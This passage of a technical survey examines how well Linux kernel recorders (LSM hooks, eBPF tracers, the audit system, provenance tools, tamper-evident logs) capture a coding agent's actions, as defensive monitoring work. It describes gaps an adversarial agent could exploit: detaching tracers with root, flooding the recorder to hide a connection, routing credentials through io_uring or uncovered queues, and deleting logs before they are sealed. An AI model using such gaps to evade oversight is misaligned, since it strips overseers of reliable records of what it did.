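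An LSM hook receives the object the kernel is about to use. The table shows what each point offers for the helper's three main actions.

| Attachment point | Helper's program starts | Helper opens `config.json` | Helper connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| System call entry | Requested program and arguments, from the caller's memory | Requested name, from the helper's memory | Descriptor number, and an address from the helper's memory |
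| System call exit | Success or an error, but the caller's old memory is gone | Descriptor number or an error | Success or an error |
| Tracepoint or kernel probe | The new process and its parent, from the kernel's data | Whatever the chosen function received | Whatever the chosen function received |
| LSM hook | The program file that the kernel will run | The file that the kernel has identified | The address that the kernel has copied |

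None of these points alone provides a complete log entry. The LSM hook for a connection runs before the kernel contacts the server, so its log entry looks the same whether or not the server accepts. A recorder can take the address from the hook and the outcome from the system call's exit, and match the two by thread, because a thread makes only one system call at a time.

LSM hooks also reduce the number of cases a recorder must handle. In *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, Pasquier, Han and colleagues (2017) describe CamFlow, a recorder that uses these hooks. They point out that Linux has separate system calls for reading a file from the current position and from a chosen position. A recorder at the system call boundary must handle both and make their entries consistent. CamFlow doesn't need a separate rule for each variant because the hooks apply to the object being accessed,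 whichever call is used.

The log is more detailed than most investigators would want. When a program opens a file, CamFlow may record a permission check for each directory in the path, another for the file, and the opening itself. The helper's single request for `config.json` could therefore produce half a dozen entries.

### How an eBPF program records an event

Adding code to the kernel once meant changing its source or loading a module, and a bug in a module can bring down the whole machine. eBPF is a safer way to do it. Following *eBPF Documentation*, a recorder of network connections would work like this:

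1. A developer writes a small program, usually in a restricted form of C, and compiles it to bytecode, a compact set of instructions that does not depend on the type of processor.
2. The monitoring tool loads the bytecode into the kernel through a system call. By default, this requires root or a specific privilege.
3. The kernel's verifier examines every path through the program. It rejects the program if it might run forever, use a variable that has no value yet, or access memory outside its bounds. It also rejects programs that are too large or complex to analyse.
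4. The kernel translates the bytecode into the processor's own instructions.
5. The tool attaches the program to a hook, such as the LSM hook for connections.
6. Whenever any process requests a connection, the kernel runs the program. It collects details such as the process, the time and the address, and writes them to a buffer.
7. The monitoring tool, which runs as an ordinary process, reads the buffer and adds the entry to its log.

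The type of buffer affects the order of the entries. The older design has a separate buffer for each processor, so if the helper starts on one processor and makes its connection on another, the connection can reach the log before the start. A newer type, available since Linux 5.8, is a single buffer that all processors share. Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer* lists keeping events in order, such as the start and exit of a process, as one of the two reasons for creating it. Either type can lose entries if the tool reads too slowly.

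The verifier establishes only that a program won't harm the kernel, which is less than its name may suggest. The documentation describes it as "not a security tool inspecting what the programs are doing." This is much weaker than the verification that Anderson required of a reference monitor. A recorder that logs the wrong address, or fails to follow child processes, can pass all the verifier's checks.

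### The recurring error in tracers

Several recorders had such faults. *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs* (Dileo, 2021), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, reviews them mainly through past versions of Tracee, Aqua Security's eBPF tracer. Most of these seemingly unrelated faults arose because the tracer took its information from the system call boundary instead of from the kernel code behind it.

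One fault affected Tracee's ability to follow a chosen process and its descendants. Tracee used to detect a new child when the call that created it returned, but the kernel starts the child before then. According to Dileo, a tracer that waits for the return misses some of the child's first operations more than 99 percent of the time. Wagner had described the same problem with ptrace. The tracer could miss the helper opening the configuration file, and if the helper immediately started a process of its own, the tracer could miss that process entirely.

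Another error kept Tracee from following processes in most containers by default. A container can number its processes separately from the host, and the call that creates a child process returns the child's number within the container. Tracee treated this as the child's number on the host. Many coding agents run in containers, and a log with this fault might contain the shell that the agent started but none of the commands run from it.

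Tracee also checked for three system calls that create processes but omitted a newer fourth one. As with the sandboxes that Garfinkel and Rossi's team discussed, its list of calls had not been updated to match the kernel.

Switching to a single tracepoint fixed all three faults, and Tracee made this change in version 0.5.4. The tracepoint is in an internal kernel function that all of these system calls use, and the kernel reaches it just before the child starts. There, the tracer has access to the kernel's own data on both parent and child, including their IDs on the host and in the container.

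The remaining fault was the argument race. Dileo found that tracers commonly read file names and command lines at system call entry, before the kernel had copied them, so the program could still change them. In some cases, eBPF could not read an argument until the kernel had read it, which left an empty command line in the log. Reading at system call exit avoids the empty entry but gives the program longer to change the value. The proper remedy is to read the kernel's copy at an LSM hook, a tracepoint or an internal function. Tracee did this for program starts from version 0.6.0.

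Dileo advises anyone who wants accurate records of system calls that "you probably shouldn't be hooking the actual syscalls". Following this advice requires a suitable place to attach elsewhere in the kernel, and some calls have none, or none that gives access to every argument. The Linux audit system avoids the problem because kernel developers placed its recording calls by hand, at points after the kernel has copied the values.

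### Where Falco, Tracee and Tetragon attach

The three best-known open-source tracers differ in how far they follow this advice. Falco's standard rules concern system calls, which it collects through an eBPF program or a kernel module. Prempti, the Falco project's tool-call monitor, logs the test command. With suitable rules, Falco would also record the helper's file and connection. Falco's events have a uniform format and cover a wide range of activity. However, a rule about opening files has to cover every system call that can open one, and the file name in an event may be only the name that the program supplied.

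Tracee still offers events for individual system calls, as well as events from the kernel functions that call the LSM hooks, and the user chooses which to record. A system call event would contain the name that the helper requested, while an event from one of those kernel functions would contain the file that the kernel found.

Tetragon, part of the Cilium networking project, records the start and exit of every process by default. To record anything else, an administrator writes a policy that names the kernel function, tracepoint or LSM hook to use. An organisation that installed Tetragon and wrote no policies would log the helper's start, parent and exit, but not the file or the connection. Two organisations with the same tracer can therefore have very different logs, and anyone who relies on such a log needs to know which hooks the tracer was configured to use.

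### Testing whether the hooks cover every operation

An LSM hook gives an accurate entry only if the kernel reaches it. Checking that the hooks cover every operation is much harder than checking the system call boundary, because system calls enter the kernel through a few well-defined points, while hooks are spread throughout the source code, wherever a developer thought an operation needed permission. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) describes a trade-off in which hooks inside the kernel are more secure and faster than system call interposition, but their coverage is harder to verify.

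Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, all at IBM, first tested the Linux Security Modules hooks by running programs and checking which hooks the kernel called. Such a test covers only the operations that the programs perform, so they then analysed the kernel's source code in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002).

The tool CQUAL lets programmers add labels to the types of variables in C and reports any inconsistent use. Zhang and colleagues used the labels "unchecked" and "checked". Each variable that referred to a protected object, such as a file, process or network socket, started as unchecked, and a call to an LSM hook changed it to checked. Any function that read or changed the object's contents had to receive a checked variable. CQUAL reported an error if any path through the code could pass an unchecked variable to such a function. The kernel had too many of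 these variables to label by hand, so a modified compiler and scripts did most of the labeling.

The analysis covered four parts of Linux 2.4.9: the file system, memory management, networking and communication between processes. CQUAL reported 524 errors, 431 of them in networking. Most were false alarms. Many came from functions that only initialised an object or counted its users, and excluding those functions reduced the total to 126.

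At least one of the errors was a real vulnerability. When a program asked to lock a file, the kernel looked up the descriptor number, passed the file to the LSM hook, and then looked up the number again before locking. Another thread could make the number refer to a different file between the two lookups, so the kernel would lock a file the hook hadn't checked. A recorder at that hook would have logged the wrong file, even though it was inside the kernel and received the kernel's own object. Zhang and colleagues noted that tests with ordinary programs would be unlikely to reveal the fault, because such programs don't change what a descriptor refers to at that moment. Later kernels included a fix.

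Other findings matter more to a recorder than to a sandbox, because one permission check can be enough for access control but a complete log needs an entry for every read and write. When the kernel writes a crashed program's memory to disk, it calls a hook when it creates the file but not for each later write. The analysis also flagged reads of mapped files, which Hi-Fi's hooks miss too, and the LSM developers confirmed that this gap was intentional.

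The analysis could also miss errors because it left out global variables, which made up less than 2 percent of the protected objects, and could overlook an object taken from a field of another data structure. It also assumed that the chosen object types covered everything that needed protection.

Even a perfect result would apply to only one version of the kernel. Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards (2002), in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, warn that later changes to the kernel may inadvertently introduce security holes. The analysis was fairly easy to repeat. It took about 40 minutes on a 667 MHz computer, mostly for compiling, and when the team moved to Linux 2.4.18, the only substantial manual work was sorting out false alarms.

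### Testing whether the hooks cover every flow of data

The IBM studies tested the hooks for access control. Fifteen years later, Georget and colleagues asked whether the hooks were also adequate for tracking information. If a system call can move data without reaching an LSM hook, a tracker that relies on the hooks will miss that movement.

They treated each system call as a graph of all the routes that execution could take through its code. Let F be the set of routes that move data, H the set that pass through an LSM hook, and I the set that can never occur. The routes that need investigation are those in F but not in H:

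P = F \ H

Complete mediation holds if every route in P is impossible, that is, if P ⊆ I.

The tool, an extension to the GCC compiler, started at each instruction that moved data and worked backwards until it reached either a hook or the beginning of the call. For each route with no hook, it collected the conditions the route required and passed them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. The tool discarded routes whose conditions contradicted each other, such as one that required a variable to be both 0 and greater than 10. Loops create infinitely many routes, so the tool analysed only routes without repetition. It dropped any condition on a variable that the loop could change, so that the result applied to any number of repetitions.

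The tool could find the hooks automatically, but identifying the instructions that moved data required rules of thumb, such as looking for the point where the checks end. The results would omit any data movement that those rules missed.

| System calls | Covered by hooks | Possible gap | No hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, writing and copying files | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving data through pipes without ordinary reads and writes | 0 | 2 | 1 |
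| Sending and receiving network data | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Creating processes and starting programs | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Message queues | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sharing memory or accessing another process's memory | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 38 calls, 31 passed. The tool found possible routes without a hook in three of the memory calls, but Georget and colleagues judged that those routes did not really move data. The two network calls with a possible gap are variants that handle several messages at once.

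The ordinary calls the helper would use to start, read a file and send data were covered. The gaps mostly affect the links between processes. For example, the helper could read a credentials file and pass the contents through an uncovered queue to a second process, which then sends them out. The log would contain the file read and the network connection but nothing to link them. An investigator tracing the data back from the connection would get no further than the second process.

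Georget and colleagues concluded that LSM could support information tracking but that its design had gaps. They left mapped files, shared memory and simultaneous data flows for later work.

### How complete are whole-system records?

Whole-system provenance recorders depend directly on these results, because they aim to record every flow of data on a computer from startup to shutdown. Bates and colleagues presented one such recorder, Linux Provenance Modules, in 2015. They wanted the record to be "gapless in its description of system activity", and argued that it was complete because earlier research had verified that an LSM hook precedes every sensitive operation, and they had placed a recording hook behind each LSM hook. Every authorised operation must therefore reach a recording hook.

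The second step is sound, but the first goes further than the research supports. One study cited for it, the CQUAL analysis, covered four parts of a kernel from 2001, found an exploitable error and had known blind spots. Linux Provenance Modules ran on a later kernel. Two years after the Linux Provenance Modules paper was published, Georget and colleagues found system calls that moved data without reaching any LSM hook. A recording hook placed behind each LSM hook would miss those movements too.

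Bates and colleagues built a stricter system, which refuses any operation it can't record. An attacker who used up the machine's memory could stop the computer from working but could not make it continue without a record. By default, Cursor's hooks let an operation proceed when recording fails.

In 2017, CamFlow's developers, Pasquier and colleagues, were more cautious, acknowledging that LSM hooks might not capture every flow of information. They wrote a patch based on the findings of Georget's team, and CamFlow has used it since version 0.3.3. They believed that CamFlow captured at least as much as earlier systems but had not formally tested this. They also pointed out that the entries must be correct and properly connected to one another, as well as covering every event.

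A year later, Pasquier, Han and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* that the LSM-based approach ensures that CamFlow can observe all information flows between processes and kernel objects. The patch is a good reason for more confidence, but it addresses the gaps that a single study found. It was also still separate from the standard kernel in November 2021, when CamFlow (2021) released a version for Linux 5.15.4. A tracer that uses the LSM hooks of an unpatched kernel may therefore lack the patch's additional coverage.

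CamFlow can also record selectively, but its developers say that a selective record is no longer complete. What can be left out depends on the question. Finding out where a result came from requires a record of every flow of data into it, while finding out where a secret went requires a record of every flow out of it. For the helper, an organisation could therefore mark its credential files and have CamFlow follow everything that received data from them. This log could show whether credentials had reached the network, but it would be of little use for finding out why a test failed.

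Recording everything added fairly little overhead in CamFlow's tests. Compiling the Linux kernel took 442 seconds instead of 433. Starting a program took 296 microseconds instead of 287, a negligible difference for a helper that runs for 40 milliseconds. Opening and closing a file took 80 percent longer, but the difference was less than a microsecond. The largest drop in speed in the server tests was 22 percent, for one database operation. Downloading a single web page produced about 12 kilobytes of records, and leaving out directories and permission checks reduced this by only 20 percent.

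Maintenance has been a bigger obstacle to using such recorders. PASS, an early system, changed 87 existing kernel files, and Linux Provenance Modules changed 74. Pasquier and colleagues, who included developers of both, report that neither team kept up with new kernels. CamFlow changed nine files, and its developers moved it across several kernel versions with a few hours of work. eBPF tracers don't change the kernel's source. The Linux kernel documentation page *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) describes how a privileged user can attach eBPF programs to LSM hooks on a running system, for access control or auditing.

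### Operations without their own system calls: io_uring

A program that handles many files or connections can spend much of its time entering and leaving the kernel. io_uring, which Linux gained in 2019, reduces this time by having the program and the kernel share two queues in memory. The program puts requests in one queue, for example to open a file, make a connection or send data, and the kernel puts the results in the other. A single system call can submit a batch of requests. In one mode, a kernel thread polls the request queue, so the program can submit requests without making a system call.

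Security tools that watched only system calls missed the file and network operations that programs queued in this way. Such a tool can record every system call and still omit most of what a program did. Before 2019, watching system calls was a reasonable way to observe nearly every request a process made, and recorders built on that assumption became less complete when their users upgraded their kernels.

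One remedy is to record further inside the kernel. When a program opens a file or makes a connection through io_uring, the kernel reaches the same LSM hook as for an ordinary request, so a recorder at that hook records the operation either way. The kernel may carry out a queued request on a separate worker thread, so the recorder must attribute that work to the process that queued it. Georget's team examined system calls one at a time, two years before Linux had io_uring, so their study does not settle whether the hooks cover every io_uring operation.

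The other remedy is to turn io_uring off. Since Linux 6.6, an administrator can disable it for the whole machine or for unprivileged programs. A seccomp filter can also block the system call that creates the queues, as Docker's default filter for containers does. The filter needs only the call's number, so seccomp's inability to read file names doesn't matter here. Programs that use io_uring for speed must then use ordinary system calls instead, which some may not be able to do.

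A tool that can do neither should at least log the creation of the queues, so that an investigator knows the rest of the process's record may be incomplete. The log entry would not include which files or servers the program used.

### Who can switch the tracer off

Ordinary programs can't alter a recorder inside the kernel, but other kernel code can. Bates and colleagues note that any module loaded into Linux has unrestricted access to the kernel's memory, so nothing protects their recorder from the rest of the kernel. They and CamFlow's developers both assume that the kernel was trustworthy at installation. To support this assumption, Bates and colleagues used a security chip that measures the software as the computer starts, so another machine can check whether the expected kernel is running. They also wrote a 135-line SELinux policy to protect the part of the recorder that runs outside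 the kernel.

eBPF has protections of its own. The kernel makes a loaded program's memory read-only, and if something tries to modify it, the kernel crashes instead of running the altered version. But an administrator has no need to modify the program, because a user with the right privileges can simply detach it. Many developers have administrator rights on their own machines, and a coding agent that can run commands as root has the same power over the tracer. This matters little with an honest agent. With an adversarial one, the tracer is reliable only if the agent's account lacks those rights.

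A virtual machine keeps the agent away from the host's kernel, but it has its own kernel, and a tracer on the host can't observe individual system calls or LSM hooks inside it. The tracer has to run inside the virtual machine, where an agent with administrator rights could detach it. gVisor creates a similar gap. A tracer on the host would record the system calls of gVisor's own kernel instead of the helper's, so the record of the helper has to come from gVisor's event feed.

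### What a kernel event leaves unexplained

A complete and accurate record of kernel events can still leave it unclear how data moved through a program. Bates and colleagues give the example of `mogrify`, which converts a batch of images from one format to another. It reads and writes several files in one run, and the kernel has no information about which input led to which output, so their recorder had to assume that every output depended on every earlier input. They fixed this by changing `mogrify` to report each conversion. The recorder accepted these reports only if the program file matched a known-good version.

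The same problem would arise if the helper read both `config.json` and a credentials file before connecting. A kernel-level log would show that the credentials could have left the machine, but not whether they did. To show that, the log would also have to include the data the helper sent, which encryption would usually make unreadable.

The log also doesn't record why the process connected. It could show the same process, file and address whether the project's tests required the connection, the model made a mistake, or planted text led the agent to install a stranger's package. Process lineage leads back only to the agent program, which may handle many requests in a day.

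## Records lost or altered after capture: the Linux audit system

Even if the kernel records every request that the 40-millisecond helper makes, an investigator may find none of those records a week later. A record passes through several buffers on its way to disk, and these can overflow. A program with enough privileges can also alter or delete the record until it reaches safe storage. The Linux audit system, the kernel's built-in recorder, has both problems. It also gives administrators unusually direct control over what happens when records arrive too fast.

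### From the kernel to the disk

Suppose that an administrator has told the audit system to record program starts, file openings and connections, and that the helper opens `config.json`.

1. As the kernel carries out the call, its audit code notes the process, the user, the working directory and the file. If the call matches one of the administrator's rules, the audit code writes several records that share an event number.
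2. The kernel puts the records in a queue in its own memory. The kernel's default limit is 64 records, which many Linux distributions raise to 8,192.
3. A kernel thread takes records from the queue and sends them through a socket to the audit daemon, auditd, a background program that runs as root.
4. auditd appends the records to a file on the local disk.
5. The operating system holds the new data in memory for a short time before writing it to the disk. By default, auditd requests a write after every 50 records. It can request one after every record, which is safer but much slower.

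A power cut loses any record not yet written to disk. auditd's standard configuration also discards old records, keeping five files of 8 megabytes each and deleting the oldest when it starts a new one. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) ran a simulated mail server for three minutes while auditd recorded 80 kinds of system call, and the log grew to 26 gigabytes. At that rate, five standard files would hold about 0.3 seconds of activity.

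### When the queue is full

If records arrive faster than auditd reads them, the queue fills up. The kernel then has to drop records, slow down the programs that produce them, or halt the machine. Administrators choose among these responses with the `auditctl` command.

| Choice | Setting | What happens when the queue is full |
|---|---|---|
| Drop records | `--backlog_wait_time 0` with `-f 0` or `-f 1` | The kernel discards the new record. With `-f 1`, it also prints a warning. |
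| Slow the machine | `--backlog_wait_time` above 0 | The process that made the call waits for room. If the time runs out, the kernel drops the record. |
| Halt the machine | `-f 2` | The kernel stops the whole machine when it would otherwise lose a record. |

By default, when the audit queue is full, a process waits up to 60 seconds for room. If there is still none, the kernel drops the record and prints a warning.

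The command `auditctl -s` displays `lost`, a count of records the kernel has dropped. Polling works well for this counter because it keeps its value between readings, but it returns to zero when the machine restarts, and an administrator can also reset it. It doesn't show which processes produced the missing records, and it excludes records that auditd received and later lost.

The time until the first loss depends on the queue's size and on how much faster records arrive than they leave. If programs produce p records a second, auditd drains d a second, and an empty queue has room for B, the queue fills after

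t = B / (p − d).

If the kernel produces 50,000 records a second and auditd reads 30,000, a queue with room for 8,192 grows by 20,000 records a second and fills in about 0.4 seconds. If processes don't wait for space in the queue, the kernel then drops two of every five new records. In a ten-second burst of 500,000 records, auditd reads 300,000, 8,192 are still in the queue at the end, and the kernel drops 191,808.

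Doubling the queue would delay the first loss by another 0.4 seconds and save only 8,192 more records. Sekar and colleagues likewise found that a larger buffer reduced losses in short runs but not in long ones. If processes instead wait for space in the queue, the kernel loses no records, but work that would otherwise take ten seconds takes about 16.

### A parallel build

A coding agent can easily cause such a burst, for example by compiling a large project on all of a machine's processor cores. In tests by Sekar and colleagues, compiling the Linux kernel took 27 million system calls of the 80 kinds they recorded. If that build lasted nine minutes, it would average 50,000 calls a second. The Linux audit system writes several records for most calls, so its queue would receive considerably more than 50,000 records a second.

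An administrator can reduce the load by recording fewer kinds of system call. Reads, writes, opens and closes make up most of the calls in a typical log. Without reads and writes, the log would still show that the helper opened a file and made a connection, but not whether it read the file or sent anything.

All processes on the machine share the queue, so a build can cause the kernel to drop records of unrelated programs. Suppose a second agent runs the test suite during the build, while the kernel is dropping 40 percent of new records. If each of the helper's three main events produced one record, and the kernel dropped each record independently, the chance that all three reached the log would be 0.6³, or about 22 percent. If the record of the helper's start were missing, an investigator might see the connection but not be able to trace it to the agent.

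### Measured losses

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, tested this with a script that started one process per core. Each process alternated between writing data and counting, and the team varied the number of system calls by changing the balance between the two. Sekar and colleagues used more ordinary programs, including the simulated mail server. The table gives some results from both teams. Sysdig and LTTng are widely used Linux recorders, and ProvBPF is a research system similar to CamFlow.

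| Workload | Recorder | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated writes, 1 core (Jiang and colleagues) | Sysdig | 33% |
| | LTTng | None |
| Repeated writes, 32 cores (Jiang and colleagues) | Sysdig | 98.9% |
| | LTTng | About 60% |
| | NoDrop | None |
| Mail server, 2-core machine (Sekar and colleagues) | CamFlow | About 66% |
| | ProvBPF | About 98% |
| | Linux audit | None, but the program ran about 8 times slower |
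| Mail server, 12-core machine (Sekar and colleagues) | Sysdig | About 60% |
| | Tracee and Tetragon | About 90% |
| | eAudit | None |

Jiang and colleagues found that the Linux audit system lost nearly all records once their script reached 1 percent of its maximum speed, while Sekar and colleagues found that it lost none but slowed programs down. The waiting time could explain the difference, since a setting of zero would cause the losses and a long wait would cause the slowdown. But the teams also used different workloads and Ubuntu releases. Anyone relying on an audit log should therefore check the settings and the counter on the machine that produced it.

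The loss rates also cast doubt on some earlier measurements of overhead. CamFlow's developers reported that it slowed programs only slightly. Sekar and colleagues measured roughly the same slowdown, but found that CamFlow was dropping most events at the time. It captured every event only after they slowed the test programs by a factor of 8 to 16.

Compiling the kernel was easier to record than running the mail server, because compilers spend most of their time computing rather than making system calls. Sysdig lost almost nothing during the build, but Tracee and Tetragon still lost a significant share. Sekar and colleagues note that the developers of these two tools may never have intended them to record every system call. An organisation that uses them for a few selected events should expect smaller losses.

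Jiang and colleagues also tested whether one program's load could hide another's activity. They overloaded the recorder with traffic to one web application, then made an unauthorised connection through another. The Linux audit system recorded nothing about that connection in any of 120 trials. Limiting each application's share of the processor did not help, because both still shared the recorder. On a machine with an adversarial agent, records may therefore be missing from the period when the agent misbehaves.

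### Recording without the bottleneck

Jiang and colleagues' recorder, NoDrop, gives every thread its own buffer. When a buffer fills up, NoDrop pauses that thread and uses the thread's share of processor time to process the records. A build that makes many system calls therefore slows itself down, while the developer's editor and the other agent's test suite keep running at nearly full speed. NoDrop slowed applications by 6.58 percent on average compared with Linux without a recorder. The processing code runs inside the monitored program's memory, so NoDrop depends on a processor feature that stops the program from changing that code or its data.

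eAudit, the recorder that Sekar and colleagues built, reduces the work per record. It uses eBPF and writes an average of 17 bytes for each system call in the mail server test, compared with 850 for auditd. It also groups calls before passing them on. On their 12-core machine, adding an item to the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the program that reads it took another 2.9. If this happened for every call, the recorder could handle only about 270,000 calls a second. eAudit instead collects about 100 calls on each core before adding them to the shared buffer, and wakes the reader once for every eight groups. The cost per call falls to

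0.8/100 + 2.9/800 ≈ 0.01 microseconds.

eAudit lost nothing in any of the tests, even at 17 million calls a second. Programs took about 18 percent longer on average, or 5.8 percent longer if one leaves out three tests designed to make as many system calls as possible.

*DPUaudit* (2025) moves the work from the main processor to a data processing unit, a card with its own processor. The card fetches events from the machine, so the machine doesn't need a program to send them. The paper reports almost no slowdown. NoDrop and DPUaudit are components of *SysArmor*, a monitoring system from Peking University's OS Lab, whose website advertises 99.9 percent log completeness. At that rate, a recorder would miss 27,000 calls during a build with 27 million system calls.

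A faster reader, such as Slack's *go-audit*, can also replace auditd while leaving the kernel's part of the audit system in place. According to go-audit's documentation, an error about missing buffer space means that the program is reading more slowly than the machine produces data, and a larger buffer may help. Sekar and colleagues note that the kernel's part accounts for about half of the audit system's overhead, which limits how much a faster reader can achieve.

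### The interval before a record is safe

Large buffers and grouping reduce losses, but they keep records in memory longer. A program with root access can alter or delete those records, as well as a log file on the local disk. Researchers use the term "tamper window" for the time before a record reaches protected storage.

Sekar and colleagues stopped test programs at random moments and found that about 80,000 to 88,000 records for auditd and 280,000 to 435,000 for CamFlow had not yet reached the log file. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar measured this delay at 1 to 10 seconds for auditd and Sysdig on a busy machine. They also timed published attacks that gain root access and then stop the recorder, and the three fastest took 8 to 15 milliseconds. A defence against these attacks has to secure each record in less than 8 milliseconds.

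eAudit's delay was about 75 milliseconds on a busy machine but about 7 seconds on an idle one. Each core had its own buffer and checked only that one, so when a core went idle, the records in its buffer stayed there. This could easily happen with a coding agent, because a developer's laptop may have little to do while the agent waits for its model. The last events of one command could remain in memory until the next command begins.

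Mishra and Sekar fixed this in WinSeal, an extension of eAudit that lets active cores empty the buffers of idle ones. If there is too little activity for this to work, a small background program triggers the emptying. The typical delay fell to less than 1 millisecond on a busy machine and 3.6 milliseconds on an idle one. Programs took 9.5 percent longer to run with WinSeal and 8.4 percent longer with eAudit in the same tests.

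Other defences rely on hardware. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) explain in *HARDLOG* that storing every record safely as soon as it appears would slow a machine down too much, so existing systems protect records in batches, for example after tens of seconds. HardLog sends records to a separate device that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. For the most critical events, such as program starts, the program waits until the record is on the device. Other records arrive within 15 milliseconds. HardLog needs the device and a modified kernel. Microsoft archived the prototype in August 2025.

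In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) argue that protecting the log is not enough if the recorder is too slow to log most of an attack. Before the monitored program continues, their system, OmniLog, moves each record into memory that the operating system cannot access. Mishra and Sekar note that the records must still reach analysts securely.

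### Storage outside the agent's reach

A simpler option is to send the records to another machine. Slack does this, and its *syscall auditing at scale* describes the aim as sending everything off the host immediately. WinSeal sends its records over an encrypted connection to a server that lets the monitored machine add records but not change or remove them. An agent that gains root access on the developer's machine can send false records from then on, or stop sending them, but it cannot change the ones already on the server.

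Sending records to a log server protects them only if the agent can't gain control of that server too. A developer's machine may contain passwords or keys for administering other systems, and an agent that finds one for the log server can delete the log there. The account that sends records should therefore have no other rights, and the credentials for managing the log should not be on any machine where the agent runs.

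Remote storage also depends on the network. If a laptop loses its connection for three minutes, the records from that time accumulate on its disk, where a program with root access can alter them. Mishra and Sekar therefore recommend that such machines also have a second protection that makes any alteration detectable.

### Tamper-evident logs

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Starting from a fixed value h₀, the recorder calculates a fingerprint for each record rᵢ that also covers the previous fingerprint:

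hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

Suppose the log has three records for the helper: r₁ for its start, r₂ for opening a credentials file and r₃ for its connection. If someone changes r₂ to name `config.json`, the fingerprint h₂ changes, which changes the final fingerprint, h₃. Removing r₂ or swapping it with r₃ also changes the final fingerprint. An investigator with a trustworthy copy of h₃ can recalculate the chain and detect any of these alterations.

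Without such a copy, anyone who can rewrite the log can also recalculate every fingerprint after the change, because the calculation uses no secret. Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If someone removes r₃ and h₃, the remaining two records still form a valid chain. To detect this, an outside witness, such as a separate server, has to keep the latest fingerprint and the number of records it covers. If the witness receives a fingerprint once a minute, someone can still remove or rewrite up to a minute of the most recent records undetected. The witness should also raise an alert when an expected fingerprint doesn't arrive.

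Secret keys can protect the records between these reports. Paccagnella and colleagues (2020) built KennyLoggings, which Mishra and Sekar describe in detail. The kernel gives each record a tag, a short code calculated from the record and a secret key. It does this during the system call, without waiting for a separate program, and then replaces the key:

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ).

The kernel erases the old key immediately, so someone who later gains root access finds only the current key and can't calculate the earlier ones from it. The auditor has the first key and can use it to calculate all the others and check every tag. This protects the records of how an attacker gained root access, if the kernel tagged them before the attacker succeeded.

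*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) points out that giving each record its own tag does not protect the end of the log, because if someone deletes the last records, the remaining ones still have valid tags. A later system, QuickLog2, keeps a single running tag that covers all the records. An auditor can then detect that the end is missing, but if the check fails, can't tell where the log was altered. The paper's own system, Nitro, also keeps a running tag but occasionally saves an encrypted copy of it, which helps the auditor narrow down the location. Without the encryption, someone could cut the log back to a saved tag and present that tag as the latest.

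Earlier systems were also slow under heavy load. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 originally reported slowdowns of about 10 percent. Mishra and Sekar measured similar slowdowns with light workloads, but with heavier ones, programs took several times longer on one core and about 30 times longer on eight. One reason is that these systems calculate tags one at a time, however many cores are busy. Nitro keeps a separate running tag on each core. Under the same conditions, Zhao and colleagues measured almost no lost records with Nitro and losses of 31 to 98 percent with other recorders.

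WinSeal gives every record a sequence number and uses it to select the key. The cores can then calculate their tags in parallel while preserving the order of events across the whole machine, which Nitro preserves only within each core. Programs took 15 percent longer with this protection on than with no recorder. Mishra and Sekar report 6 percent for Nitro, but add that its records remain in memory about a thousand times longer than WinSeal's.

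Sequence numbers also help with accidental losses. In KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, if one tagged record goes missing, the auditor uses the wrong key for the next one, and every later check fails. In WinSeal, the auditor can see which number is missing and still verify the rest. The auditor can't tell from the missing number whether the system was overloaded or someone deleted the record. Mishra and Sekar let administrators decide whether to treat a missing record as a sign of an attack.

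Detecting an alteration does not restore the original record. Mishra and Sekar explain that an investigator who learns only that someone deleted records should assume, to be safe, that the attacker may have compromised everything on the machine. A copy of the records on another server could show that the damage was limited to one file.

None of these methods detects an event that the recorder never captured. If the kernel drops r₂ before calculating its fingerprint, r₁ and r₃ still form a valid chain. The chain is also valid if r₂ contains a false file name because the helper changed the name while the recorder was reading it. Tamper evidence shows that a record has not changed since the recorder sealed it, but not that the record was correct or that the log is complete.

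### What a log should state about its gaps

An investigator who finds no record of the helper's connection needs to know whether the log would have contained one. The log can help by recording its own limits. The table uses invented values for a machine where an agent ran a large build.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| What the recorder covers | Program starts, file openings and connections on this machine, but not inside virtual machines |
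| When it was running | From 09:00:02, with no interruptions |
| Losses | 191,808 records between 14:02:10 and 14:02:20, because the queue was full |
| Response to a full queue | Drop records and print a warning |
| Shortened entries | Command lines cut after 32 arguments |
| Delay before outside storage | Normally under 10 milliseconds, but up to 3 minutes during a network failure at 15:10 |
| Latest outside check | Server confirmed the fingerprint of record 8,412,007 at 17:00:00 |
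| Oldest record still available | 3 June |

Most of these entries are easy to produce. A small program can read the kernel's `lost` counter every second and log each increase with the time. Recorders also often limit long values. eAudit keeps at most 32 arguments of a command, and NoDrop truncates values longer than 80 bytes. Shortened entries need their own mark, because without one a long command line could look complete when its most important part is missing.

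The loss entry is useful even though it can't identify the missing records. Suppose the investigator knows from another source that the test suite ran at 14:02:15. The log has no record of a connection by the helper at that time, but the kernel was dropping about two in five records, so the investigator can't conclude that the helper made no connection. If the suite had run at 14:05, after the losses ended, the absence of a record would be much better evidence that it made none.

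## Linking kernel events to an agent's decisions: AgentSight and later systems

A kernel log can trace the helper's connection back to the agent program, but can't identify which of the many requests the program handled that day led to it. A tool-call log links the command `npm test` to a request but doesn't record what the command did.

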